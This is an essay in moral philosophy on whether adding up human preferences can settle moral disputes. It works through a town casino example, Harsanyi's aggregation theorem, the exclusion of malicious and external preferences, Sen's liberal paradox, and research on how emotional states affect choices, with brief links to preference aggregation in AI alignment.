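# Can aggregating human preferences settle moral disagreement without first deciding which preferences count?

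## What would it mean to settle a moral disagreement by adding up preferences?

Preference aggregation combines what many people want into a single ranking or choice. In moral philosophy, it is the core of preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. In economics and political science, it is the subject of social choice theory, which goes back to the eighteenth-century Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. The American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the theory its modern form in 1951. AI developers now face the same problem, because a system with millions of users has to behave in some way even when they disagree about how it should.

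Some people hope to settle moral disputes by aggregating preferences. Suppose a town is arguing about whether to allow a casino. One resident thinks gambling preys on the poor, and another thinks adults may spend their money as they like. The town could find out how much everyone affected wants each outcome and do whatever best satisfies those wants overall, without working out who has the better argument. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a version of this in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). He said he did not want to impose his own beliefs on ChatGPT, and that it should reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view". He also said that he and the board make the final decisions about the system's code of behaviour, so presumably they would set the weights.

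### Why the idea appeals

Adding up preferences is attractive partly because it seems to require only facts about what people want. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi (1977) defended the principle of preference autonomy, which holds that the ultimate criterion for what is good or bad for a person can only be that person's own wants and preferences. He was arguing against philosophers who based morality on direct intuition, and he observed that most people raised in slave-holding or caste societies claimed a clear intuition that their society's practices were justified. What people want looks like a firmer starting point, since an investigator can ask them.

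The method also appears to treat people equally. Harsanyi proved that a rational moral ranking that respects unanimous preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and he made the weights equal by adding an axiom that everyone counts alike. He thought the whole argument rested on "very weak philosophical assumptions". In theory, two people who give everyone's interests the same weight will rank any two societies the same way if they agree on how much each person stands to gain or lose, so any moral disagreement between them would be about facts.

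Adding up preferences also spares its user from choosing a moral theory, which matters a good deal to people who build AI systems. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) collects several statements of the worry, including one from the team behind Delphi, a model that makes moral judgements, who held that scientists alone should not impose their own values on what they build. Aggregation often happens whether or not anyone planned it. Developers commonly train language models on the judgements of many annotators, who pick the better of two answers, and fit one scoring function to all the picks. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the annotators really disagree, fitting that function is no longer just estimation but preference aggregation.

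### The terms

A preference, here, is a person's ranking of one option above another, sometimes with a strength attached. It is subjective, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) includes this in its definition. "Ana prefers the casino to the empty lot" is a statement about Ana, and it can be true whether or not the casino is the better use of the land.

A utility function assigns higher numbers to options a person prefers more. If the numbers record only the order of those preferences, then 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 carry the same information, and adding them to anybody else's numbers is pointless. To measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another, economists look at risky choices. Harsanyi gives the example of a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the stake, but if the man is choosing consistently,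 winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing the $5.

That measures strength within one life. Comparing the strength of Ana's preferences with Ben's requires a further assumption, that people who differ in taste and upbringing are otherwise much alike. Harsanyi thought everyone already relies on this assumption, for instance when a family on a trip has one nut left and must decide who needs it most. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, calls the claim that there is a common scale highly contentious, but grants it for the sake of argument. I also assume a common scale in the casino example below, because the problem of selecting which preferences count arises even when they are measured perfectly.

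An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice, and summing is one such rule. Rabinowicz imagines a teacher who is going to meet two students. The teacher would like to cycle, with strength 4, but the students are already waiting and would like the teacher to drive, with strengths 3 and 2. The sum for cycling is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so the teacher should drive, even though the preference for cycling is the strongest of the three.

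The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* formally defines an aggregation rule as one that assigns an outcome to each possible combination of votes, for a fixed set of people and a fixed decision. Somebody has to supply the people and the votes before the rule can be applied. A selection rule specifies whose preferences, of what kind and from what time, enter the aggregation rule. In the cycling case, nobody notices the selection rule because there are only three people, their wishes are reasonable, and the matter will be over within a few hours.

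### Three meanings of "settle"

To settle a dispute can mean just to fix a decision. The council counts preferences, the casino opens or doesn't, and everyone can get on with their plans. This is worth having, but a coin toss or a dictator could also provide it. The people who lost the count can go on believing that the winners are doing something wrong, and the count doesn't rule out that they are correct.

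A much more ambitious meaning is showing which side is right. There is a famous result that seems to promise this. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a vote on some matter of fact, such as a defendant's guilt, where each voter is more likely than not to be correct and the voters err independently. Under those conditions a majority is more reliable than any one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. (If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic makes the large majority almost always wrong.)

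The theorem is about judgements, though, and a preference such as "I want a casino" is not a guess at anything. One could instead ask people for their moral judgements and treat those as guesses at a moral truth. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this assumes there is such a truth, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that made voting attractive. A preference utilitarian can use preferences directly, because on that view the right act is the one that best satisfies them, so a correct sum does show who was right. But this works only for someone who has already adopted the theory, and the proposal was supposed to make adopting one unnecessary.

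A third meaning, between these two, is reaching a result that the losers have reason to accept. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish a theoretical justification, which shows that a rule is correct, from a political one, which shows that it is legitimate to bind people by it. Even if nobody can show that a rule is correct, giving everyone affected a say might still justify it politically. An opponent of the casino could think the decision mistaken and yet accept it, because the town counted her objection like anybody else's. This seems the most promising reading of the proposal, but it also depends most on how the count was done. Steingrüber and Baum raise what they call a bootstrapping problem. Any recognisably democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions, for example that votes should be equal or that debate should exclude nobody, and some of the people it binds may reasonably reject them.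 They think the proposal's defenders have to answer this objection, but they don't regard it as decisive.

### A town and a casino

Suppose the town has three residents, Ana, Ben and Cai. Each resident's preference is a number on a common scale, positive if they want the casino to open and negative if they want it not to. The town opens the casino if the sum is above zero.

Ana has just had a thrilling night at a casino in another town, and her enthusiasm will cool by next week. Cai opposes the casino partly because of a belief that casinos bring burglaries, which is false in this invented town. There is also a reliable forecast of what each of them will want in ten years, when Ana will be tired of the noise and traffic.

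| Preferences counted | Ana | Ben | Cai | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expressed today | +6 | −2 | −3 | +1 | Open |
| When calm | +2 | −2 | −3 | −3 | Don't open |
| Calm, with Cai's false belief corrected | +2 | −2 | +1 | +1 | Open |
| Ten years on | −4 | −2 | +1 | −5 | Don't open |

Each row accurately records what these three people want, or would want, under some description. The sums are correct and the aggregation rule is the same throughout, yet the decision reverses from each row to the next.

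The town might try to avoid choosing between the last two rows by using both. Let d be the weight on the later total, relative to a weight of 1 on the earlier one. The combined score is then 1 − 5d, which is above zero only if d is below 0.2. So the casino opens if the town gives wishes ten years from now less than a fifth of the weight of present ones, and otherwise it stays shut. The town still has to choose a value for d, and the table gives no basis for choosing it.

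Ben's score stays at −2 throughout. Suppose he would never set foot in the casino and wouldn't notice it from his house, but objects because he thinks gambling is wrong. His preference is then an external preference, one about how other people live rather than about his own life, and some would say it has no place in a sum of what is good for each person. Without it, the corrected total is +3 and the later total is −3, so the combined score is 3 − 3d. The casino then opens for any d below 1, meaning whenever the town gives later wishes even slightly less weight than present ones. With Ben included, the threshold was 0.2.

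Ben's case also shows why Altman's phrase is less simple than it sounds. An average of moral views would consist entirely of convictions like Ben's, while an average of what people want for their own lives would exclude them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that discussions of aggregation often conflate the two kinds of average.

### The thesis

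The thesis to be tested is that choosing a selection rule is itself a moral choice. Whoever picks the calm row over the excited one needs a reason, and so does whoever gives Ana's later wishes a fifth of the weight of her present ones. The natural reasons, such as that cool judgement deserves more respect or that a person's future self has a claim on what happens now, look like the sort of premise the proposal was meant to avoid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that when an AI system could follow several sets of preferences, it is unclear which it should follow without further normative considerations.

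Some critics make a stronger claim than the one here. *Justice After Identity* (2026), an essay on language models and justice, treats human preferences as evidence about how an AI system should behave and denies that they are the final standard. The thesis here doesn't require that denial, because even someone who thinks preferences are the final standard has to say which ones count.

It could also be false, or true only in some cases. If Ana, Ben and Cai had all been at +5 in every row, there would have been no need to choose among the rows, and many real disputes may be closer to that than to the table. Some fact about rationality, or about what a preference is, might also determine which row to use without any help from ethics. Harsanyi believed something like this about mistakes and passing emotions. He wanted to count what people would prefer with full information, careful reasoning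 and a suitable state of mind, and he maintained that this was still an appeal to their own preferences. But he also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even where they survive that correction, because he held that morality rests on goodwill towards others. Excluding them is a moral judgement, which he made openly, even if correcting for mistakes and passing emotions is not.

### Cycles are a different problem

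A better-known difficulty with aggregating preferences, found by Condorcet, concerns the aggregation rule. Suppose the town now has three possible uses for the site, and three residents rank them. Ana puts the casino first, then a park, then housing. Ben puts the park first, then housing, then the casino. Cai puts housing first, then the casino, then the park. Ana and Cai prefer the casino to the park, Ana and Ben prefer the park to housing, and Ben and Cai prefer housing to the casino. These majorities form a cycle, so whichever option the town builds, two of the three residents would have preferred the same alternative.

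Switching to a different voting method does not remove the difficulty. Different methods can produce different winners from identical votes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes. As the same encyclopedia's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, Arrow proved more generally that, except in the simplest cases, no procedure can simultaneously handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimity, prevent one person's ranking from always prevailing, and compare any two options only by how people rank those two.

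These problems can arise even when it is clear which preferences count. The three residents in Condorcet's case could be calm, well informed and certain never to change their minds, and their majority preferences would still form a cycle. The choice of preferences can also matter when aggregation is straightforward. With only two options there are no cycles, and the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method that handles every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds positively to changes of mind. Suppose the town takes a majority vote on the casino instead of adding up preferences. On today's preferences the casino loses two to one, although the sum was positive, because a vote ignores how much more Ana cares. It also loses on the residents' preferences when calm and on their preferences ten years later, but it wins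 two to one once Cai's mistake is corrected.

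## Does the main argument for maximising preferences say which ones count?

The casino table shows four sets of preferences but no way for the town to choose between them. A defender of aggregation might reply that the town has no choice to make, because the best argument for adding up preferences already determines which ones to add. That argument is the theorem Harsanyi published in 1955 and restated in 1977.

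### The theorem step by step

The theorem is about lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes and known probabilities. The 1977 version is in an essay that the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams reprinted in their collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). The theorem starts by assuming that individuals are rational. Each person can rank all the lotteries without circular preferences, avoids any option that does worse than another however events turn out, and cares only about the possible prizes and the events that determine which one they get. Preferences must also be continuous, which means that if Ana ranks a park above a casino and a casino above an empty lot, some gamble between the park and the empty lot is exactly as good to her as the casino. Anybody who meets these conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function.

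The next condition is that someone, no matter who, ranks the lotteries from a moral point of view just as consistently. This moral ranking therefore has its own utility function, W.

The last condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that A is morally better than B if at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves also includes ties, so that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the lotteries are morally equally good.

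From these conditions it follows that

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where U₁ is the first person's utility function, U₂ the second person's and so on, and every weight a is positive.

A small example shows why the argument leads to adding utilities. Outcome X gives Ana a utility of 10 and Ben 0, outcome Y gives Ana 0 and Ben 10, and outcome Z gives them 5 each. A coin toss between X and Y has an expected utility of 5 for each of them, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z. By the Pareto condition, the moral ranking must place the toss and Z equally. The moral ranking also follows expected values, so the toss, and therefore Z, must score halfway between X and Y. Adding utilities meets this requirement, since all three outcomes score 10, but multiplying them does not, since Z scores 25 while X and Y score 0. Only weighted sums (plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking) meet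 the requirement for every possible mixture of outcomes.

An egalitarian may well object, because Z guarantees an equal result while the toss guarantees that one person gets everything. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality matters in itself has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition when it applies to prospects rather than to final outcomes. So the theorem has moral content even before we ask which preferences to use.

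The weights could also still differ from person to person. To make them equal, Harsanyi adds symmetry, the requirement that W stay the same if any two people swap utility levels. But equal weights mean little until everyone's utilities are on one scale. Ana's choices don't fix the zero or unit of her utility function, so halving all her numbers would describe her choices equally well. On today's preferences the casino's total would then be 3 − 2 − 3 = −2 instead of +1, and the town would keep it shut. Harsanyi fixes the scale with his assumption that people are much alike beneath their differences. He concedes that nobody can test this assumption directly, but argues that the belief that other people have feelings at all depends on it too. Greaves accepts that without a standard for comparing people's utilities, the theorem supports at most a weighted sum with unknown weights.

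### The theorem takes preferences as given

The derivation doesn't specify where the utility functions come from. The rationality conditions require each person's preferences to be consistent, but not wise, calm, well informed or kind. Ana's preferences can be consistent while she is still thrilled by her night out, and Cai's ranking can be consistent even though it depends on a false belief about burglaries. If the preferences in every row of the table meet the conditions, the theorem applies to every row and supports four different moral rankings equally.

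The axioms require consistency, which rules out some sets of preferences. People's actual choices under risk often break the axioms, and for such cases Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, suggested using what they would prefer in ideal conditions. This is the closest the axioms come to favouring some preferences over others. But there are usually many ways to make an inconsistent set of preferences consistent, and the axioms don't determine which one to use.

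Harsanyi also argued for the same conclusion in another way. He imagined someone choosing between two societies with an equal chance of turning out to be any member of the chosen society, with that person's tastes as well as income. A rational chooser, he argued, would pick the society with the higher average utility. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, argues that impartiality alone doesn't establish this and that the argument needs further assumptions, including the equal probabilities and the claim that everyone who imagines being in other people's positions would compare those positions in the same way. Even if these assumptions are granted, the chooser has to know whether to imagine being Ana at the roulette table or Ana after she has calmed down.

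Harsanyi saw early on that his axioms don't settle which preferences count. In a footnote to his 1955 paper, he acknowledges that some readers will think he trusts consumers too much. He says they may take "preferences" to mean "true" preferences, those a person would show with perfect information, logic and care, or the preferences people ought to have by some ethical standard, although the ethical reading would remove most of what made the postulates individualistic. The mathematics is the same for both readings as it is for actual preferences. Under the ethical reading, someone could decide beforehand that the residents ought to hate gambling, apply the theorem to those preferences, and prove that the casino should stay shut.

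### Correcting mistakes and passing emotions

By 1977 Harsanyi held that social utility must be based on people's true preferences, which he had earlier treated as an optional interpretation. A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that rest on factual errors, careless reasoning, or emotions strong enough to hinder rational choice. True preferences are what remains once all of these are corrected. Harsanyi kept to this view, and the abstract of *Utilities, preferences, and substantive goods* (1996) contrasts modern economics, which uses actual preferences, with ethics, which has to use informed ones.

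Under Harsanyi's definition, the row to use in the casino case is the one in which everyone is calm and Cai knows the facts, with a total of +1. The definition doesn't cover whether to use the preferences that the residents will have in ten years. A further problem, which has its own literature, is whether anyone can specify the right state of mind or amount of information without relying on values.

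He defends the switch by arguing that it would be absurd to say we have the same moral obligation to satisfy people's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. Many people will agree, but this is a claim about moral obligation that is not in any of the axioms.

A better argument comes from the Pareto condition. Suppose the probabilities are not known, Ana is sure the casino will flourish, Ben is sure it will go bankrupt, and each is keen to bet a house on it. Both prefer betting to not betting, so the condition implies that betting is better, even though at least one of them must be wrong. Greaves reports that Mongin and his fellow economist Claude d'Aspremont criticised the condition along these lines. They held that individuals are sovereign about their tastes, but that their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. Anyone who agrees has a good reason to correct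 beliefs before aggregating preferences. But that reason depends on a view about which parts of a person's outlook others should defer to, and one needs that view to judge whether the Pareto condition is acceptable at all.

The premise is at least mild. According to *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000), Harsanyi thought it legitimate to correct a person's utility function if the person would approve of the correction after learning of the mistake and the harm it was likely to do. Cai might well say, "I only objected because of the burglaries." The correction would then rely on a standard Cai already holds.

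### Excluding malice

Harsanyi's other restriction excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. It is harder to present as deference to the people who hold those preferences, because it gives no weight to a sadist's wish to hurt someone even when the sadist is calm, careful and fully informed.

Harsanyi bases morality on goodwill. He argues that goodwill towards one person, however great, can't oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. In Harsanyi's view, the malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", and the hostile part has no claim to be considered.

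This argument does not follow from the axioms, and in some cases it conflicts with them. Suppose Dan envies Eve her second boat and would like it sunk. Eve has forgotten that she owns it, and neither she nor anyone else minds what happens to it. Since Dan prefers that the boat sink and no one prefers that it float, the Pareto condition implies that sinking it is morally better. If Dan's envy is excluded, the two outcomes are equally good. To keep both the condition and the exclusion, Harsanyi has to apply the condition only to people's preferences with the envy removed. Chang notes that Harsanyi elsewhere spoke of a "censored utility function", and somebody has to do this censoring before the theorem can be applied.

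Dan's case also shows that Harsanyi's reason doesn't cover everything on his list. The reason is about helping someone to hurt a third person, and sinking the boat hurts nobody. If anything, goodwill towards Dan seems to be a reason to sink it.

It is also unclear where the list should end. Harsanyi links it to a wider distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, which he took from the German philosopher Leonard Nelson. He admits in a footnote that Nelson gave no clear formal criterion for telling them apart. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of the distinction would be a major step forward for utilitarianism, but left it for another occasion. Without one, it is hard to say whether a poor resident who resents the casino owner's fortune is envious or has noticed an injustice. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher whose essay appears in the same collection, treats the misery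 that envy causes as one of the utilitarian reasons for a fairly equal distribution of goods. Two utilitarians could therefore disagree about taxation simply because only one of them counts the frustrations of the envious.

### Should moral convictions enter the sum?

Ben opposes the casino because he thinks gambling is wrong, and his score is −2. If he felt twice as strongly, the calm and corrected total would be 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, and his conviction would be enough to keep the casino shut. Harsanyi classified preferences like Ben's differently over the years, while keeping the same theorem. In the 1955 paper he put a person's values, including ethical considerations, among the "subjective" preferences. In 1977 he distinguished personal preferences, which go into the sum, from impartial moral preferences, which the sum is supposed to produce. By 1988, according to Chang, he had come to exclude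 every preference about what other people get, even affectionate ones.

He came round to the position of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Chang describes Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought utilitarianism was appealing because it gives everybody's wishes equal weight. But he argued that once external preferences count, an applicant's prospects depend partly on how much other people like or respect him, which he called a form of double counting.

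The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences is a form of undercounting, since it ignores something people want. Chang thinks the charge of double counting begs the question, because it holds only if one has already decided that these preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase to summarise his argument rather than to make it.

Dworkin's argument concerns someone like a Nazi, who prefers that the wishes of Jews count for less. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's wishes count equally, so Dworkin says a utilitarian can't treat this preference neutrally, as one more taste to satisfy. Chang doubts that doing so would be contradictory. A utilitarian may think a theory false, argue against it, and still count the disappointment of those who believe it. It is odd for a moralist to give weight to preferences based on views he rejects,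 but it isn't illogical. Harsanyi's symmetry axiom doesn't help Dworkin either, because it requires the Nazi's utility to have the same weight as everyone else's, whatever the Nazi wants.

Excluding external preferences also creates problems. Dworkin would leave out even a wish about one's own life if it depends on a moral view. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would have to ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would count it as a gain if they recycled less. He prefers to count moral convictions about how to live one's own life and discount those about how others should live. Ben's principled wish to stay away from the casino would then count, but his wish that nobody else should go would have no weight.

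### A unanimous preference that reverses

One might hope that the Pareto condition, at least, is safe from all this, because when everyone agrees it hardly matters how to weigh them. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, found a case in which it matters a great deal. Two men called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out their rankings:

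| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more. Prude would rather suffer through it than let Lewd have it. A liberal would say that each man should decide about his own reading. Lewd would rather read the book than have no one read it, so between those two options, he should read it. Prude would rather no one read it than read it himself, so between those two, no one should. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto condition requires the same ranking. These rankings form a cycle in which Lewd reading beats no one reading, no one reading beats Prude reading, and Prude reading beats Lewd reading.

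The preferences that the two men share are largely about each other. If only their preferences about their own reading count, Lewd wants to read the book and Prude wants not to, so both are better satisfied when Lewd reads it than when Prude does. They are still unanimous, but their ranking is reversed. Harsanyi called the Pareto condition "hardly objectionable", yet which of these two outcomes it ranks higher depends on which preferences count.

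There is no consensus on what to conclude from the case. Sen took it to show that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, and Sen and Williams argue that a man's desire about his own reading may matter more than a stronger desire about someone else's. Chang would let people trade their rights away, so Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude reads the book if they both really want that. Either way, the outcome depends on something besides the strength of the two men's preferences.

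### Counting everything

A utilitarian can avoid these difficulties by excluding no preferences, and Hare comes close to doing so. On his view, to make a moral judgement is to prescribe the same treatment for everyone in a given type of situation, whichever position in it one might occupy. The person judging has to set their own ideals aside when making the judgement, and then count them along with everyone else's, since Hare treats an ideal as a kind of desire. He corrects desires for ignorance and confusion, much as Harsanyi does, but he doesn't exclude cruel ones. He accepts that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied.

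Hare thinks this admission is harmless because no actual Nazi had desires that strong. He adds that our moral intuitions developed for cases we are likely to meet, so they prove little about far-fetched ones. In real life, he argues, the victim suffers more than the sadist enjoys, sadists can often find other pleasures or even a cure, and indulging sadism has terrible side effects.

Hostile preferences don't need to be intense to prevail if enough people hold them. Suppose a man's preference not to be expelled has a strength of 1,000 units, and each hostile neighbour's preference to expel him has a strength of 1. With 1,001 such neighbours, the sum favours expulsion. Chang credits this objection to Harsanyi, who made it against Hare in 1988. Hare answered that the necessary numbers would still be unrealistically large, and that in practice it is better to encourage people to give up harmful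 desires. But then whether the expulsion is wrong depends on how many neighbours are hostile and whether they can change. Chang also points to more realistic cases, such as immigration rules or laws against homosexuality, where counting hostile preferences might change the outcome of a close decision.

J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian who measured welfare by happiness, was more willing to count everything. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), he imagines a universe containing one conscious being, who wrongly believes that others are in agony and is delighted by it. Smart thinks this universe is better than an empty one, because the deluded sadist is happy and there is nobody to harm. He thinks it disgusts us because sadists in our world nearly always do harm, so we have learned to hate sadism itself. In the same way, we would dislike cheese if every taste of it in childhood had come with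 an electric shock.

This view is about pleasure, and it doesn't transfer neatly to preferences. The deluded sadist enjoys himself, but he wants other people to suffer, and since there are no other people, his preference isn't satisfied. Nor does Smart claim that logic obliges anyone to count sadistic pleasures. He calls disagreement about them a disagreement about ultimate ends, and says he isn't much moved to argue with those who differ, because the disagreement will rarely affect what anyone does. Smart therefore treats counting everything as a moral position, which it is.

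### Can people's own preferences justify the filtering?

If some preferences must be excluded, people's other preferences might provide the grounds for excluding them. The political theorist Robert Goodin tries to show this in *Laundering preferences* (1986). He describes rights as output filters, which block certain decisions whatever people want. He favours input filters, which keep certain preferences from being counted, and he thinks much of this filtering can appeal to what the people concerned already want.

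Some of his grounds are easy to accept. Choices can misrepresent preferences, such as when someone acts in ignorance. People also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker may wish he didn't want to smoke, and ignoring his craving respects that wish. And people may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others do the same. Ben might drop his objection to his neighbours' gambling if they dropped their objections to his church bells.

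But these grounds work best on people who are already partly willing. A contented fanatic has no wish to be rid of his fanaticism and may refuse any truce. Goodin allows for hypothetical agreements as well as real ones, but someone must then say what the fanatic would agree to, and why an agreement he never made should bind him. The smoker is a difficult case too. Goodin acknowledges that if preferences differ only in strength, there is no reason always to favour a weak wish about one's desires over a strong desire. To justify always doing so, he says, one must appeal to something further, such as self-respect.

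Goodin has a more ingenious argument about the sadist. He says that humiliating a person is satisfying only because people have a dignity that dogs lack. The sadist's desire therefore implies a preference that others' dignity be recognised, and Goodin concludes that public policy should respect this implied preference over the stated one. The sadist does need his victims to have dignity, and perhaps needs society to acknowledge it, but he also wants to be free to violate it. It is unclear why the part of his desire that he would disown should override the part he cares about.

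Goodin's remaining argument is that the reason for aggregating preferences limits which ones to aggregate. He quotes Harsanyi's point that if we satisfy people's preferences out of human sympathy, sympathy can't require us to help sadists cause suffering. This justifies leaving out sadistic preferences, but only for someone who aggregates out of sympathy. A town council that counts preferences to keep the peace has no such reason to exclude them, and might keep the peace better by placating its sadists. Goodin allows that we may want to filter out more than people's own preferences can justify, and that we would then have to rely on ideals that don't depend on what anyone wants.

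### How much extra morality each filter needs

Neither filter follows from the axioms, but the extra premises they require are not equally controversial. Correcting mistaken preferences requires a premise such as "respecting people means considering what they would want if they knew the facts". Harsanyi and Hare both accept something like this, and so might most people on either side of a real dispute about a casino. The premise is still a moral one, but people may be able to accept it without first settling their original disagreement, which is roughly what the proposal requires.

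Excluding external or malicious preferences requires further justification. Ben thinks his objection to gambling is the most important thing he has to say about the casino. Excluding that objection in the name of equal respect, or of each person's freedom to live as they like, means taking a side on whether the town may act on such objections. So does counting it at full strength, and the residents may be arguing about exactly that question.

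Harsanyi did not think reason alone could settle such a question. He wrote that rational argument can establish only "hypothetical imperatives", which tell people what to do if they want to act in ways an impartially sympathetic observer would approve of, or if they want their behaviour to satisfy certain axioms. He did not consider this a real setback, because he thought useful moral discussion had always required some shared commitments. It may not be a setback for Harsanyi and Hare, who both held that a moral judgement gives equal weight to everyone's interests, but the proposal was supposed to help people who don't share those commitments.

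## Should a preference formed in strong emotion count as much as a calm one?

The town opens the casino if it counts Ana's excited score of +6, and keeps it shut if it counts the +2 she will give next week. Harsanyi would use the calmer score, but it isn't obvious that Ana's excitement hinders rational choice. It might just make her want the casino more.

### Hume on calm and violent passions

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, denied that a passion can be mistaken just because it is strong. He argued that a passion is a feeling that, like thirst, doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false. He allowed people to call a passion unreasonable only if it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. Even then, Hume thought, the judgement is at fault,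 not the passion. Cai's opposition to the casino is unreasonable in the first sense, since it depends on burglaries that won't happen. Ana's enthusiasm isn't, as long as she is right about what casinos are like.

Hume thought that when people say reason has overcome passion, one passion has usually overcome another. Some desires, such as kindness to children, normally cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. But calmness doesn't make a desire wise or benign. Hume's list of calm desires includes resentment, which can also be violent, and a person may calmly plan revenge for ten years.

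A calm desire can also be a strong one. Hume points out in *Of the causes of the violent passions* that a settled passion can govern someone's whole conduct without any visible agitation. He adds that the same good produces a violent passion when near and a calm one when far away. A rule that favours calm preferences will therefore tend to favour those people form at a distance from what they are choosing.

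Hume admired people whose calm passions prevail, and called this virtue strength of mind. But we can admire Ana for waiting a week without thinking her first score was a mistake.

### Hunger and snacks

Psychologists have studied this contrast as one between hot and cold states. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, discusses hunger, pain, craving, anger, fear and similar conditions, which feel good or bad in themselves and also change how much a person wants other things. He argues that being in such a state has a disproportionate effect on what people do and tends to "crowd out" their other goals. He also argues that people who aren't in such a state give too little weight to the ones they will be in later, the ones they were in before, and the ones other people are in now.

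Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested part of this on 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack to be delivered in a week, either healthy (an apple or a banana) or unhealthy (a chocolate bar, crisps or nuts). Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The researchers also varied the delivery time and told people when it would be. Each of the four groups had 50 people.

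| When choosing | At delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 13 of 50 |
| Hungry | Full | 22 of 50 |
| Full | Hungry | 27 of 50 |
| Hungry | Hungry | 39 of 50 |

People took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also affected the choice, even though it would be long gone by the time the snack arrived. Hungry people and full people misjudged what they would want in the opposite state about equally badly.

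A week later the researchers let everyone choose again. Of the 99 people who had ordered fruit, about 70 now took something unhealthy, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Hunger can't explain all of this, because many people switched even in the groups whose appetite was the same both times. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switching to the extra weight people give immediate rewards, which is impatience rather than emotion.

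The researchers inferred hunger from the time of day, so the late-afternoon group may also have been tired or bored. Other experiments have found a similar pattern with states other than hunger. In one that Read and van Leeuwen describe, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz, and those who hadn't yet tried the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, published in Psychological Science, reports that people who weren't tired underestimated how much tiredness had influenced past behaviour, including their own. Neither experiment repeats the snack study, but both support the idea that people in a cold state misjudge hot ones.

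Preferences formed in a calm state aren't necessarily more accurate. Read and van Leeuwen hold that the preferences that matter are the ones people will have when they experience the consequences. By that standard, the workers who ordered after lunch for an afternoon when they would be hungry ordered too much fruit.

### The case for the calm preference

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Most people think the crew were right to obey the first order. Ulysses held his calm preference before the song and would hold it again afterwards, whereas the other lasted only as long as the music. He hadn't misjudged his future state, either. As Read and van Leeuwen note, he knew his preferences would change and wanted to overrule them. (Their own standard, applied strictly,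 would seem to have the crew untie him.)

Other people may also produce hot states on purpose. Loewenstein mentions interrogators who deprive prisoners of sleep until they will give up years of freedom for an hour's rest, and salespeople who insist on an answer today because they know the urge will fade. If the town counted whatever Ana felt when asked, the casino company could sway the result by buying everyone a night out and holding the count the next morning.

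Later endorsement, which people also often cite, is weaker evidence than it looks because people generally judge once they have calmed down. Ulysses will be grateful to his crew, and Ana may be glad that the town waited, but both would be judging from a calm state. Loewenstein argues that people gradually forget how strongly a hot state affected them, so their past behaviour comes to puzzle them. Some of their regret may therefore come from poor memory.

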